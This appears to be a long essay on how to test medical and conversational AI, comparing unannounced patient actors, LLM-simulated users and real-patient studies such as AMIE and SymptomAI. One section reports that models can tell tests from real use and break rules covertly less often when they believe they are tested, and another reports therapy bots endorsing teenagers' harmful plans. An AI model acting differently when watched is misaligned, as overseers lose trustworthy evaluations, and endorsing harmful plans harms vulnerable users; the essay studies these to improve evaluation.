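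Researchers have good evidence that doctors rarely notice the actors. In the review by Hrisos and colleagues, the detection rate was about 3%, though this figure comes from three reports that seem to cover the same 20 American physicians. Rates were also low elsewhere. The Dutch doctors did not detect an actor in any of 156 visits. In China, 3% of doctors surveyed afterwards described a suspicious patient who matched the actor, and Grand Challenges Canada, which funded the Delhi study, reports a detection rate of 4.7%. There may be some selective reporting, because *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) found no information on detection in 48 of 128 articles.

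Clinicians can treat an actor differently from a real patient even when they don't notice the actor. In *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2020) found two studies, in Kenya and Malawi, that compared actors' reports with reports from observers who watched consultations with real patients. The two methods agreed 37% to 95% of the time, depending on the action.

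This is hard to interpret because the observers and the actors attended different consultations. The real patients may have needed different things, or the doctors may have tried harder with an observer in the room. Actors tended to report the same amount of correct care as observers or less, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Aujla and colleagues conclude that no method should be called a gold standard. The case for unannounced actors rests on their avoiding known distortions, such as doctors performing for an observer, rather than on evidence that their results match those of real patients.

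### What actors cannot supply

An actor can't produce a broken arm, a pregnancy or an abnormal scan, so Zeng and colleagues chose cases without obvious physical signs. The actors in China also refused invasive tests and never went for their X-rays, so the researchers couldn't see what a doctor would have done with the result. To find out, they showed X-rays of real tuberculosis patients to doctors at county hospitals. Of those who had ordered an X-ray for the actor, only 32% mentioned possible tuberculosis. County hospitals had managed 90% of actors correctly by the study's standard, but that standard didn't cover what doctors did after ordering a test. An AI could also recommend the right scan and then misinterpret the result, and testing it with actors wouldn't reveal the error.

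An actor also doesn't get better or worse. Most people with a cough and fever don't have tuberculosis, so a doctor might reasonably try a simple treatment first and test only those who come back. Sylvia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and 11% of the doctors asked the actor to return. They scored those visits as failures unless the doctor also referred the patient or ordered a test. But the doctors' choices varied so much that few seem to have been following a deliberate wait-and-see plan.

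The Dutch study had the same difficulty with diabetes. Doctors performed only 34% of the obligatory actions for the actor playing a diabetic patient, compared with 58% to 69% for the other complaints. They said they would normally spread the care of a chronic illness over several appointments.

A patient's history with a clinic is particularly hard to fake. *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial* describes how researchers planted invented medical records in 50 general practices so that actors could visit as existing patients. The trainee doctors detected the actors in 74 of 287 visits, or about a quarter, mainly because of flaws in the records and in the acting. Using actors to test an AI with access to medical records would also require planted records, and records that look artificial to a trainee may also look artificial to a language model.

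Real patients also don't arrive in the proportions that a researcher chooses. Kwan and colleagues note that actors learn not to mislead the doctor, while many real patients give a confused account of their problems. Doctors may treat educated actors differently from less educated patients.

Even with the right cases, the average quality of care depends on how many patients each doctor sees. Suppose a village has one doctor who always manages a case correctly and one who never does. A study that sends one actor to each will find correct care in 50% of visits, but if 80% of patients go to the good doctor, 80% get correct care. When Kwan and colleagues weighted their results from the Indian city of Patna by the number of people in each waiting room, the share of cases managed correctly rose.

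Testers can use statistics on real patients to correct the mix of cases, but not to make the actors more confusing. They could at least write some cases in which the patient contradicts himself, leaves things out or wanders off the subject.

### Tests that an AI can recognize

Several causes of the gap between exams and practice don't apply to AI. An AI doesn't get nervous in exams, and it doesn't earn more when a patient buys antibiotics, unless someone designs it to. It also doesn't get tired, whereas doctors in Mumbai managed the same tuberculosis cases worse in the evening than in the morning.

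But models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

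The difference was larger in the 2026 OpenAI study of stored conversations, where GPT-5.2 identified nearly all conventional evaluations as tests and rarely misidentified real conversations as tests.

According to Aujla and colleagues, clinicians in recent studies in poorer countries detected at most 5% of actors and mistook 1% to 6% of real patients for actors. Clinicians could therefore hardly tell the two apart, while GPT-5.2 did so almost perfectly. By this standard, a conventional AI evaluation is like an exam that clinicians are told about in advance.

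These figures probably overstate how often a model suspects a test on its own, because the researchers asked it directly. Suspicion also matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that believing they were being tested made models break rules covertly less often. It's less clear that a model would diagnose better in a test, since it has no obvious reason to hold back with real patients. I worry more about behavior that the model has learned testers look for, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or admits that it is unsure.

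Continuing stored conversations, as OpenAI did, keeps artificial cues out of the user's words, although the surrounding software can still reveal that the conversation is a test. A clinic that deletes its conversations can't do this. Its closest alternative would be to have actors use the AI through the ordinary patient interface, typing in their own words, with the usual small mistakes and digressions.

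The clinic could also test whether the model can detect actors, as researchers do with doctors. Before deleting the real conversations, it could mix them with actors' conversations inside its own system and have the model label which are staged. It should report how often the model mistakes actors for patients and patients for actors. Labeling 40% of the actors as fake is not a problem if the model also labels about 40% of real patients as fake, because it is then not telling the two groups apart.

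### Posing as users of a live AI

A tester can also evaluate an AI product the way an unannounced actor evaluates a doctor, by opening an ordinary account and talking to it. This tests the product that people actually use, including its hidden instructions, safety filters and any connected tools. The tester keeps only their own conversations. Kwan and colleagues point out that economists have long used the same approach, called audit studies, to detect discrimination in housing and hiring.

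In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented three fictional troubled teenagers to ten publicly available bots that offered therapy or companionship. Each teenager asked each bot to support two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. Four of the ten bots endorsed at least half of the six proposals they received, and none opposed all six.

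This is strong evidence that these products could fail in this way, because Clark tested the products themselves and not laboratory copies. It doesn't show that a third of real teenagers' conversations go wrong, because Clark chose the proposals for being bad, and real teenagers might hint at such a plan over several weeks instead of asking for approval. Six proposals per bot are also too few to rank the bots reliably.

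A tester can repeat a case more often with an AI than with a doctor. Aujla and colleagues report a limit of three visits a day for each actor, to keep the checklists reliable, while a tester can send a chatbot the same opening message a hundred times and save every reply. The tester can therefore change one detail at a time, as Currie and colleagues did with the pharmacy. For example, a tester could present the same symptoms as a man and as a woman, or with and without insurance, and see whether the advice changes. But the company may update the product during the audit, so the tester should spread the runs of each version evenly over that period.

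A tester with a new account is like a patient seeing a doctor for the first time. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may treat someone who has used it for six months differently from a new user, and to find out, the tester would need months to build a believable history.

Outsiders can audit only the products they can sign up for. To test an AI used inside a hospital, they would need the hospital to let them in and create records for them. The hospital could ask its staff for the kind of advance consent the Chinese doctors gave. It would also need a way to stop fictional emergencies from taking up beds.

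## How well do language models stand in for real users?

The virtual patients that Zeng and colleagues compared with actors were menu-based. Simulated users now run on language models, so they can generate an answer to any question and play the same role thousands of times. Developers commonly use them to test conversational AI, often without checking whether these simulated users behave like the people they replace.

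### How testers build a simulated user

A simulated user starts with facts that the AI under test can't see. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives each simulated customer a short task. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer would exchange only the thermostat. A simulated patient gets a case file. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2025) filled in a template with each patient's main complaint, other symptoms, medical history, medications and habits.

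Many testers give the simulated user a persona, which affects how it talks. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated psychiatric patients personality traits and a social background.

The simulated user also needs disclosure rules, because a language model tends to reveal too much too soon. The last rule in the template above is to open with the main complaint and mention other symptoms only when the doctor asks or they become relevant. Mohammadi and colleagues labeled each fact by how the patient should disclose it: volunteer it, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only in answer to a direct question, or hold it back at first because it is sensitive.

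Finally, a stopping rule ends the conversation. Some tests stop when the AI gives its diagnosis. Mohammadi and colleagues set a limit of 16 exchanges, which favors an AI that gets to the point quickly over one that would do better with a longer conversation.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the effect of these details by having two psychology experts interview two versions of the same 30 simulated patients. One version had only the raw case and an instruction to play the patient, and the other had the structured profile with its disclosure rules. The experts noted excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 plain versions and 3 of the structured ones, and average authenticity rose from 3.47 to 4.50 out of 5. The experts' first diagnosis also matched the intended one more often with the structured versions (29 times instead of 24), but this isn't clearly an improvement, because the program that wrote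 the profiles knew the diagnosis and could add details that fit it. The patients may therefore have been more typical of their illness than real patients are.

### Replacing the simulator with people

The most direct check is to replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the AI and the task the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this on τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people in the United States, 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

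The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. One person who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for identification with just a name and a ZIP code, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite full sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into a likeness index, the User-Sim Index. It is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover behavior: communication style, how the customer shares information, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth measures whether the simulator rates the agent as people do, and the sixth whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people. Each behavior score averages several measurements of the form

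$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the human one. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. For very short messages, GPT-4o scores only 7.

The sixth score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. To calculate this error, the researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and compare success rates within each group:

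$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b w_b\,|s_{\text{sim},b}-s_{\text{people},b}|$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of tasks in group $b$, and the two $s$ terms are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. If the simulator overstates the agent's success rate by 20 points on easy tasks and understates it by 20 points on equally many hard ones, the average success rate is right but the calibration error is 20 points.

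The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of them with one another. But the index mostly measures fidelity. Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap, and ratings of the agent account for about 4. The agent's success rate, which testers usually want to predict, accounts for only 0.6.

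GPT-4o had a lower index, 71.2, and a communication-style score of 31.5, but its calibration error of 9.6 points was the lowest of the 16 simulators in the main results. The error between groups of people was 8.1 points. DeepSeek-V3.1's error was 11.9, within the margin of error of GPT-4o's, so it's unclear which of the two predicts success better. GPT-4o sounded much less like a customer, but that didn't obviously make it a worse predictor.

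The index also compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety among simulated customers. Suppose half of all real customers are always polite and half never are. A simulator whose customers are each polite half the time would get a perfect score for politeness, but an agent that can't handle rude customers would do better in the simulation than with real customers.

A simulated customer's ratings of the service are a poor substitute for a real customer's. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. τ-bench's automatic scoring, which checks whether the final database matches the expected one, isn't a good substitute either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.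 The check also passed 81% of the conversations in which people said the agent had correctly explained that company policy didn't allow the request, so a pass doesn't always mean the customer got what they wanted.

### Who the simulator represents

*Lost in Simulation* tested a different agent, GPT-4o, on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the model that simulated the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate by almost 9 points, from 67.0% to 75.9%. A buyer comparing two vendors' published scores could therefore mistake an easier simulated customer for a better product.

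The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of these tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. The agent had succeeded on exactly half of these tasks with simulated users, so the simulated success rate was about right on average for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

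These calibration errors are probably too high because of how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated user, used the number of successes as its difficulty level, and compared people's results with those same runs. But a task on which the agent succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five runs, which would put it in the 0% group. People would then seem to do better on it than the simulation predicted. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this sorting would produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points even with a perfect simulator. The sorting doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of speakers, though, because the researchers compared both with the same simulated runs.

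Giving the simulator better instructions has had mixed results so far. When the researchers told it to be polite only once or twice per conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a more elaborate persona that revealed information gradually, expressed uncertainty and pushed back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The calibration error also rose, from 18 to 29 points.

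Both studies kept one agent fixed while people played the customer, so neither shows whether simulated users would rank several agents in the right order.

The people in both studies were also playing roles from a task card. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and attributed 62% and 40% of them, respectively, to the customer alone. Some of the human failures came from participants misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. Real customers have no card to misread, so an agent might do better with them than with these participants. It might also do worse, because real customers change their minds, get angry about their own money, or give up. The gap between simulated users and people with real needs could therefore be larger or smaller than either study found.

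### Patients who are hard to interview

Medical simulators have a similar problem with overly helpful patients. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this matters, using 300 cases from a synthetic dataset and from real emergency department records. They gave each simulated patient two of six communication problems: poor memory, limited health literacy, distress, rambling, reluctance to admit things such as drinking, and fixed ideas from reading about symptoms online.

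A simulated patient told to act confused may invent symptoms, so the system checks each reply before the AI doctor sees it. It splits the reply into separate medical claims, looks up related terms in a medical vocabulary, and compares them with the patient's record. If the record lists chest pain but no diabetes, "my chest feels heavy" passes and "I take my diabetes pill" doesn't. If a reply fails, the model has up to two attempts to rewrite it. Checking and rewriting replies lowered the rate of invented symptoms from 24.2% to 6.7%, but also slightly lowered the average realism rating, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5.

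The table shows how often seven AI doctors reached the right diagnosis.

| AI doctor | Clear patients | Patients with communication problems | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 |
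| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 |

The seven models rank in the same order in both columns, so someone choosing among them could have tested with only the clear patients and made the same choice. But if all real patients were like the difficult ones, estimates from the clear patients of how often a model would be right would have been off by 15 to 25 points.

Real patients presumably don't all communicate like the difficult ones, and the study involved no live patients, so it can't show how common or severe these problems are in a clinic. If 40% of patients communicated like the difficult ones and the rest like the clear ones, Qwen's accuracy would be 78.4%. Some of the drop in accuracy isn't specific to AI, because a human doctor would also find it harder to diagnose someone who conceals their drinking.

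The causes of the errors may be more useful to know than the size of the drop, because a clinic could look for these causes in a small number of real conversations. Mansouri and colleagues attributed 44% of the failures to patients' digressions, which misled the AI, and 38% to vague everyday terms, such as "sugar problems," that the AI didn't ask about.

### Sounding like a patient

Many studies of simulated patients test whether the patient seems human. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues showed 50 psychology students 20 samples of patient dialogue. Half of the patients' replies came from resident doctors who had acted as patients for medical students, and half came from GPT-4o answering the same questions. Half of the psychology students got a short hint that computer replies contain fewer "ums" and repeated words, and tend to be more formal and sometimes longer.

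| | Students who took GPT-4o for a computer | Students who took the human for a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 32% | 22% |
| With the hint | 52% | 15% |

The difference between the two columns is the best measure here of how well students could tell GPT-4o from an actor. It was 10 points without the hint and 36 with it, so unprepared students could barely tell them apart, but a few sentences of advice helped a lot. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o had passed a Turing test because students identified it less than half the time on average. That rate is a weaker measure, because the students called most of the replies human, whether GPT-4o or an actor had written them. An AI under test may have learned the same cues, such as the absence of "um," and may notice that its patient is simulated.

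Even a perfect result would show only fidelity. A simulated patient could sound completely natural and still mention the decisive symptom in the first sentence, which would make every AI doctor look good. This experiment couldn't have detected that problem, because the doctor's questions came from an old transcript and stayed the same whatever the patient answered. The human replies were acted, so the comparison also has the staged-reference problem.

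In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with the same kind of acted dialogue, and no model was the most human-like on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were among the closest to the actors' in meaning, but they were longer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the actors' average of 12.9 words per reply, while Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. All ten models kept closer to the doctor's question than the actors did, and on average they expressed more fear, disgust and sadness.

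Evaluators could reasonably use these measures to reject a simulator that produces 90-word turns, but the measures can't show which of the remaining simulators would give the most accurate test. The researchers also warn against treating resemblance as evidence of clinical correctness.

### Did AI personas miss patients' confusion?

In *AI Personas Fail to Predict Real Patient Confusion*, Yesil (October 2026) warned hospitals against relying on simulated patients to check discharge notes, the instructions that patients take home. According to Yesil, simulated patients act like confident, well-educated readers and don't show the confusion that real patients have, especially over notes that are short but medically complex.

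In the underlying study, *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (2026), Ma, Zhu and colleagues asked 99 people on a paid survey site to imagine being patients and read three of four real, anonymized notes. For each note, participants answered eight questions about its contents, such as whether they knew the names of all the medications, and two about how clear or difficult it was. Four language models answered the same questions while playing readers of different ages, ethnicities, genders and education levels.

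The study supports part of the warning. All four models chose "I don't know" or "not provided" less often than people did. On three of the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it had identified basic facts for which most people chose one of those two options. But on the four questions about whether the reader could find specific information, Sonnet's most common answer matched people's 24% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6's matched 83% of the time, so a hospital that used Opus would have had a much smaller problem. The comparison doesn't show whether the models or the people were right, because a reader who says that a medication is missing may have overlooked it.

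Readers without a college degree mostly rated the short, complex note as clear, but Sonnet gave it lower clarity ratings when simulating them. This is the opposite of the claim about short, complex notes, at least for Sonnet and these readers. The ratings come from only two questions about one note, and people who call a note very clear may still have misunderstood it.

Every model matched less-educated readers worse on factual questions, as Yesil also reports, but the difference is small. On average, the models' most common answers were about 0.1 of a step further on the answer scale from those of less-educated readers than from those of college graduates. The less-educated readers also agreed less among themselves. When Ma and colleagues split each group randomly in half, the two halves of the less-educated group differed by 0.08 of a step more than the graduate halves did. So most of the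 gap could be because less-educated readers' answers are harder to predict.

In an earlier version of the study, an abstract submitted in December 2025, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Simulating the Patient's Perspective*) reported 97% accuracy for simulated men and 44% for simulated women. The published version found smaller gender differences that favored men in some models and women in others.

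None of the readers was a patient leaving hospital, and only one was 65 or older. People who are ill, tired and worried might find the same notes much harder to understand, so the models could be missing more confusion than this study could detect.

### The case for better simulators

The simulators in these studies seem to exaggerate their roles. The simulated customer is too polite, the patient too afraid, and the less-educated reader too confused, possibly because a model given a short description uses a stereotype to fill in the rest. If so, the model needs more information about how people actually behave.

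A more capable model may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, models with better general performance weren't reliably more faithful simulated users. Four models trained to imitate users or talk like humans also scored poorly on the likeness index, and one sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. But none of the four had been trained on τ-bench conversations with people, so training on conversations from the setting where the AI will work might still help.

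Real conversations are the natural source for that, such as the more than 2,000 behind *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (July 2026). A clinic that has to delete its recordings can't build such a collection, but it may not need one, because the behavior scores in the likeness index require only averages, such as the share of very short messages or how much patients say in their first two turns. The clinic could calculate these averages before deleting the conversations and, if its rules allow, release them so that a developer can adjust the simulator until it matches. The clinic should then check the result against averages from a different set of conversations, because a simulator can match the first set without becoming more realistic in general.

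Some early evidence also suggests that a carefully built simulator can identify the better of two systems. Mohammadi and colleagues compared their psychiatric interviewing system with a language model given plain instructions, first on 81 simulated patients and then on 101 adult volunteers. With the simulated patients, their system's first diagnosis was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the plain model. With the volunteers, their system agreed with psychologists 79.6% of the time on whether the interview supported any diagnosis at all, compared with 65.4% for the plain model.

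The same system won both times, which is encouraging. However, the tests measured different things, and with about 50 volunteers per system, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the second test runs from about −3 to 31 points. With only two systems, even a useless simulator would have a 50% chance of picking the winner. The tests also used diagnostic interviews, so they provide little evidence about simulated therapy clients, who would have to change over the course of treatment.

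## What happened when clinical AI moved from simulation to real patients?

Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, outperformed primary care physicians when it interviewed patient actors, and roughly matched physicians when it interviewed real patients in a clinic. The switch to real patients may not explain the difference, because the AI, the physicians' working conditions and the scoring also changed.

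### AMIE with actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 written cases from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each case, an actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each listed possible diagnoses.

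AMIE's lists contained the right diagnosis more often than the physicians' did, whether specialists counted only the first entry or the first ten. The physicians named 5.4 diagnoses on average and AMIE named ten, which explains some of its lead on the longer lists but not why its first guess was also right more often. Specialists preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. Specialists saw no significant difference on their other two measures, which both concern safety: whether the advice to seek more urgent care was appropriate, and whether the answers were free of invented facts.

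The researchers also had AMIE make diagnoses from the transcripts of the physicians' chats. It did about as well as it had with its own chats, and better than the physicians. So AMIE seems to have been no better than the physicians at asking questions, but better at interpreting the answers. The physicians had only text to work from, and most were not used to seeing patients by text chat.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

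Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched the screen. Each patient's own physician then received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and decided on a final diagnosis for each.

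AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%, 95% confidence interval about 82% to 94%). It was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' physicians, without knowing which were which. They rated the two lists of diagnoses equal in 67 cases, preferred the physician's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. They rated the treatment plans equal in 47 cases, preferred the physician's in 26 and preferred AMIE's in 25. The clear differences were in the plans' practicality and cost-effectiveness. For practicality, 91 of the physicians' plans got the top rating, compared with 73 of AMIE's. For cost-effectiveness, 86 of the physicians' plans did, compared with 66 of AMIE's.

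### Did AMIE get worse?

The two studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| | With actors | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | A model trained further on medical conversations | Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions, then the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What physicians had | A text chat | A visit in person or by telehealth, the patient's records, and usually AMIE's transcript |
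| The right answer | Written into the case | Taken from the chart after eight weeks |
| Lists of diagnoses | Full length | Cut to the length of the shorter list |
| Result | AMIE more accurate | No significant difference |

The move to real patients helped the physicians most. They could examine the patient and look up old test results, and AMIE could do neither. Many could also read what AMIE had found out, including its list of possible diagnoses. Cutting the lists to equal length mostly removed entries from AMIE's, which tended to be longer. These differences could have erased AMIE's lead even if it interviewed real patients as well as it had interviewed actors.

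It's also possible that real patients were harder for AMIE and that a newer model made up for it. The study can't distinguish these explanations. Testing the clinic's version of AMIE on the old actor cases would have helped, because any difference between its accuracy on those cases and in the clinic couldn't have come from a change of model. Brodeur and colleagues did try that version on simulated patients, but they did so to develop the system, not to predict how it would do in the clinic.

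Context probably explains much of the physicians' lead on cost and practicality. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, point out that the physicians knew the clinic and had information that AMIE lacked. There is more reason to recommend a scan, for example, when the patient's abdomen can't be examined by hand. The evaluators also judged practicality within their own health system, which is hard to do for a written case that isn't set in a particular clinic. An earlier actor study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, used 100 cases built around British treatment guidelines, but a plan can follow a guideline fully and still be hard to carry out in Boston.

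The 90% figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 35 patients, the final diagnosis was the physician's own judgment, with no test or specialist to confirm it, and that physician may have read AMIE's list first. In 57% of the 44 surveys from physicians who had read the transcript or summary, the physician said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If AMIE's list influenced the diagnosis, AMIE was scored partly against its own suggestions. The effect may be small, since AMIE's accuracy was only somewhat lower for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test.

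The patients were also a selected group. Patients from about 10% of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study agreed to take part. The researchers excluded people with mental health complaints, known pregnancies or emergencies, people whose primary language wasn't English, and people who had a phone but no computer. People over 60 made over half of all urgent care visits, but only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older.

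Because of one of these exclusions, the clinic study left out many of the people who could have shown whether a likely weakness seen in simulation was real. When Tu and colleagues tested AMIE on fully simulated patients with different personalities, it coped with most of them but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy.

### What the actors got wrong

Physicians who read the Boston transcripts rated AMIE's conversations even more highly than specialists had in the actor study, though the Boston study used a newer model. But the real patients gave lower ratings than the actors had. The biggest difference was in trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy.

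An actor who admits to an invented drinking problem has nothing to lose if the chat leaks, so actors probably can't predict how much real patients worry about privacy, however well they play the illness. Most patients said they would be happy to use AMIE again despite the low trust. But a patient who doubts that a chat is private may leave something out, and neither study measured how often that happened.

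Real patients also didn't always have the complaint in their file, whereas an actor's complaint is scripted to match the case. Two of the 114 people who started a chat had booked for one reason but wanted to discuss something else, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. The researchers removed both under the exclusion rules. In ordinary use, AMIE would have to deal with such patients, and checking the booked complaint in advance wouldn't catch them all.

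Other failures came from the surrounding systems. Twelve of the 114 participants dropped out because of system failures, technical trouble or departures from the protocol. After 50 chats, AMIE had become so slow that the team switched to the smaller model. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, physicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. These problems don't reflect on AMIE's medical reasoning, but patients get little benefit from even an excellent interview if the physician never sees it.

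### How safe is zero out of 100?

The supervising physicians never stopped a chat, although they could do so if they saw a risk of harm, if AMIE upset the patient, or if the patient asked to stop. The long-run rate of stops could still be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no stops in $n$ chats is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, there would be no stops in 100 chats 37% of the time.

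The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit is 2.95%). The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. At a 3% rate, AMIE would have had to be stopped more than 40 times if it had interviewed the patient at every visit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

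Even the 3% limit applies only to similar patients under similar supervision. The patients knew a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with AMIE or push it toward bad advice. Clinic staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognize one. Recognizing emergencies was also one of the areas where AMIE had not done better than physicians when tested with actors.

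Brodeur and colleagues describe three cases in which the supervisor stepped in with a remark but did not need to stop the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it mistook a past operation for a future one. The base model's training data ended in January 2025, before any of the chats, so the model may have misjudged the current date. A simulated patient scripted to say the surgery was "two months ago" would not expose that error, because AMIE could tell the surgery was in the past without knowing the date.

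The Lancet published the study in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Three in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%, and six in 100 gives about 2.2% to 12.6%. These figures matter more than the zero for anyone planning to run AMIE without a supervisor, because nobody would be there to make the corrections.

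### SymptomAI and its 13,917 participants

A second Google project reached far more people but had less information about what was wrong with them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offered a symptom-checking chatbot to Fitbit app users in the United States, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the chatbot. In the basic version, the user led the conversation. The other four drew out more information before settling on possible diagnoses, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the chatbot chose itself.

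All four were significantly more accurate than the basic version, by about 28% on average. This is the study's most reliable result, because random assignment makes the groups comparable and any errors in the recorded diagnoses should affect them all about equally. It also supports a basic assumption behind acted and simulated interviews, that a medical chatbot's questions matter as well as its knowledge.

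To find out what participants had, the researchers asked them what a healthcare provider had told them, either right after the chat or two weeks later. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis, so the accuracy results rest on this smaller group. Physicians checked the chatbot's answers for a random 517 of them, and an automated rater checked all 1,228. When the researchers looked for patterns in heart rate and sleep across all participants, they used the chatbot's own first diagnosis as the label. That may be useful for studying Fitbit data, but it can't test whether the chatbot was right.

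Relying on self-reported diagnoses can also make the score too low or too high. People misremember what a doctor said, and doctors make mistakes, so a correct answer from the chatbot may count as an error. The score may be too high because some participants saw the chatbot's suggestions before they went to a doctor and could have repeated them there. Others already had a diagnosis when they started and may have described their symptoms in their doctor's terms.

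Demographics and type of illness barely predicted who would report a diagnosis, so the 9% who did don't seem to have been very unusual. The researchers also ran the chatbot with 1,509 people from a general survey panel, whose mix of illnesses was noticeably different. The chatbot's first five suggestions included the reported diagnosis 72.6% of the time for the panel, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users.

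Breda and colleagues also had physicians read the chats and list their own diagnoses. The chatbot did better, with an odds ratio of 2.56. The physicians couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor. The result matches what Tu and colleagues found with actors, where AMIE diagnosed better from a given transcript than physicians did. That part of the simulated result seems to carry over to real people. The Boston result is compatible with this, because the physicians there had much more information than a transcript.

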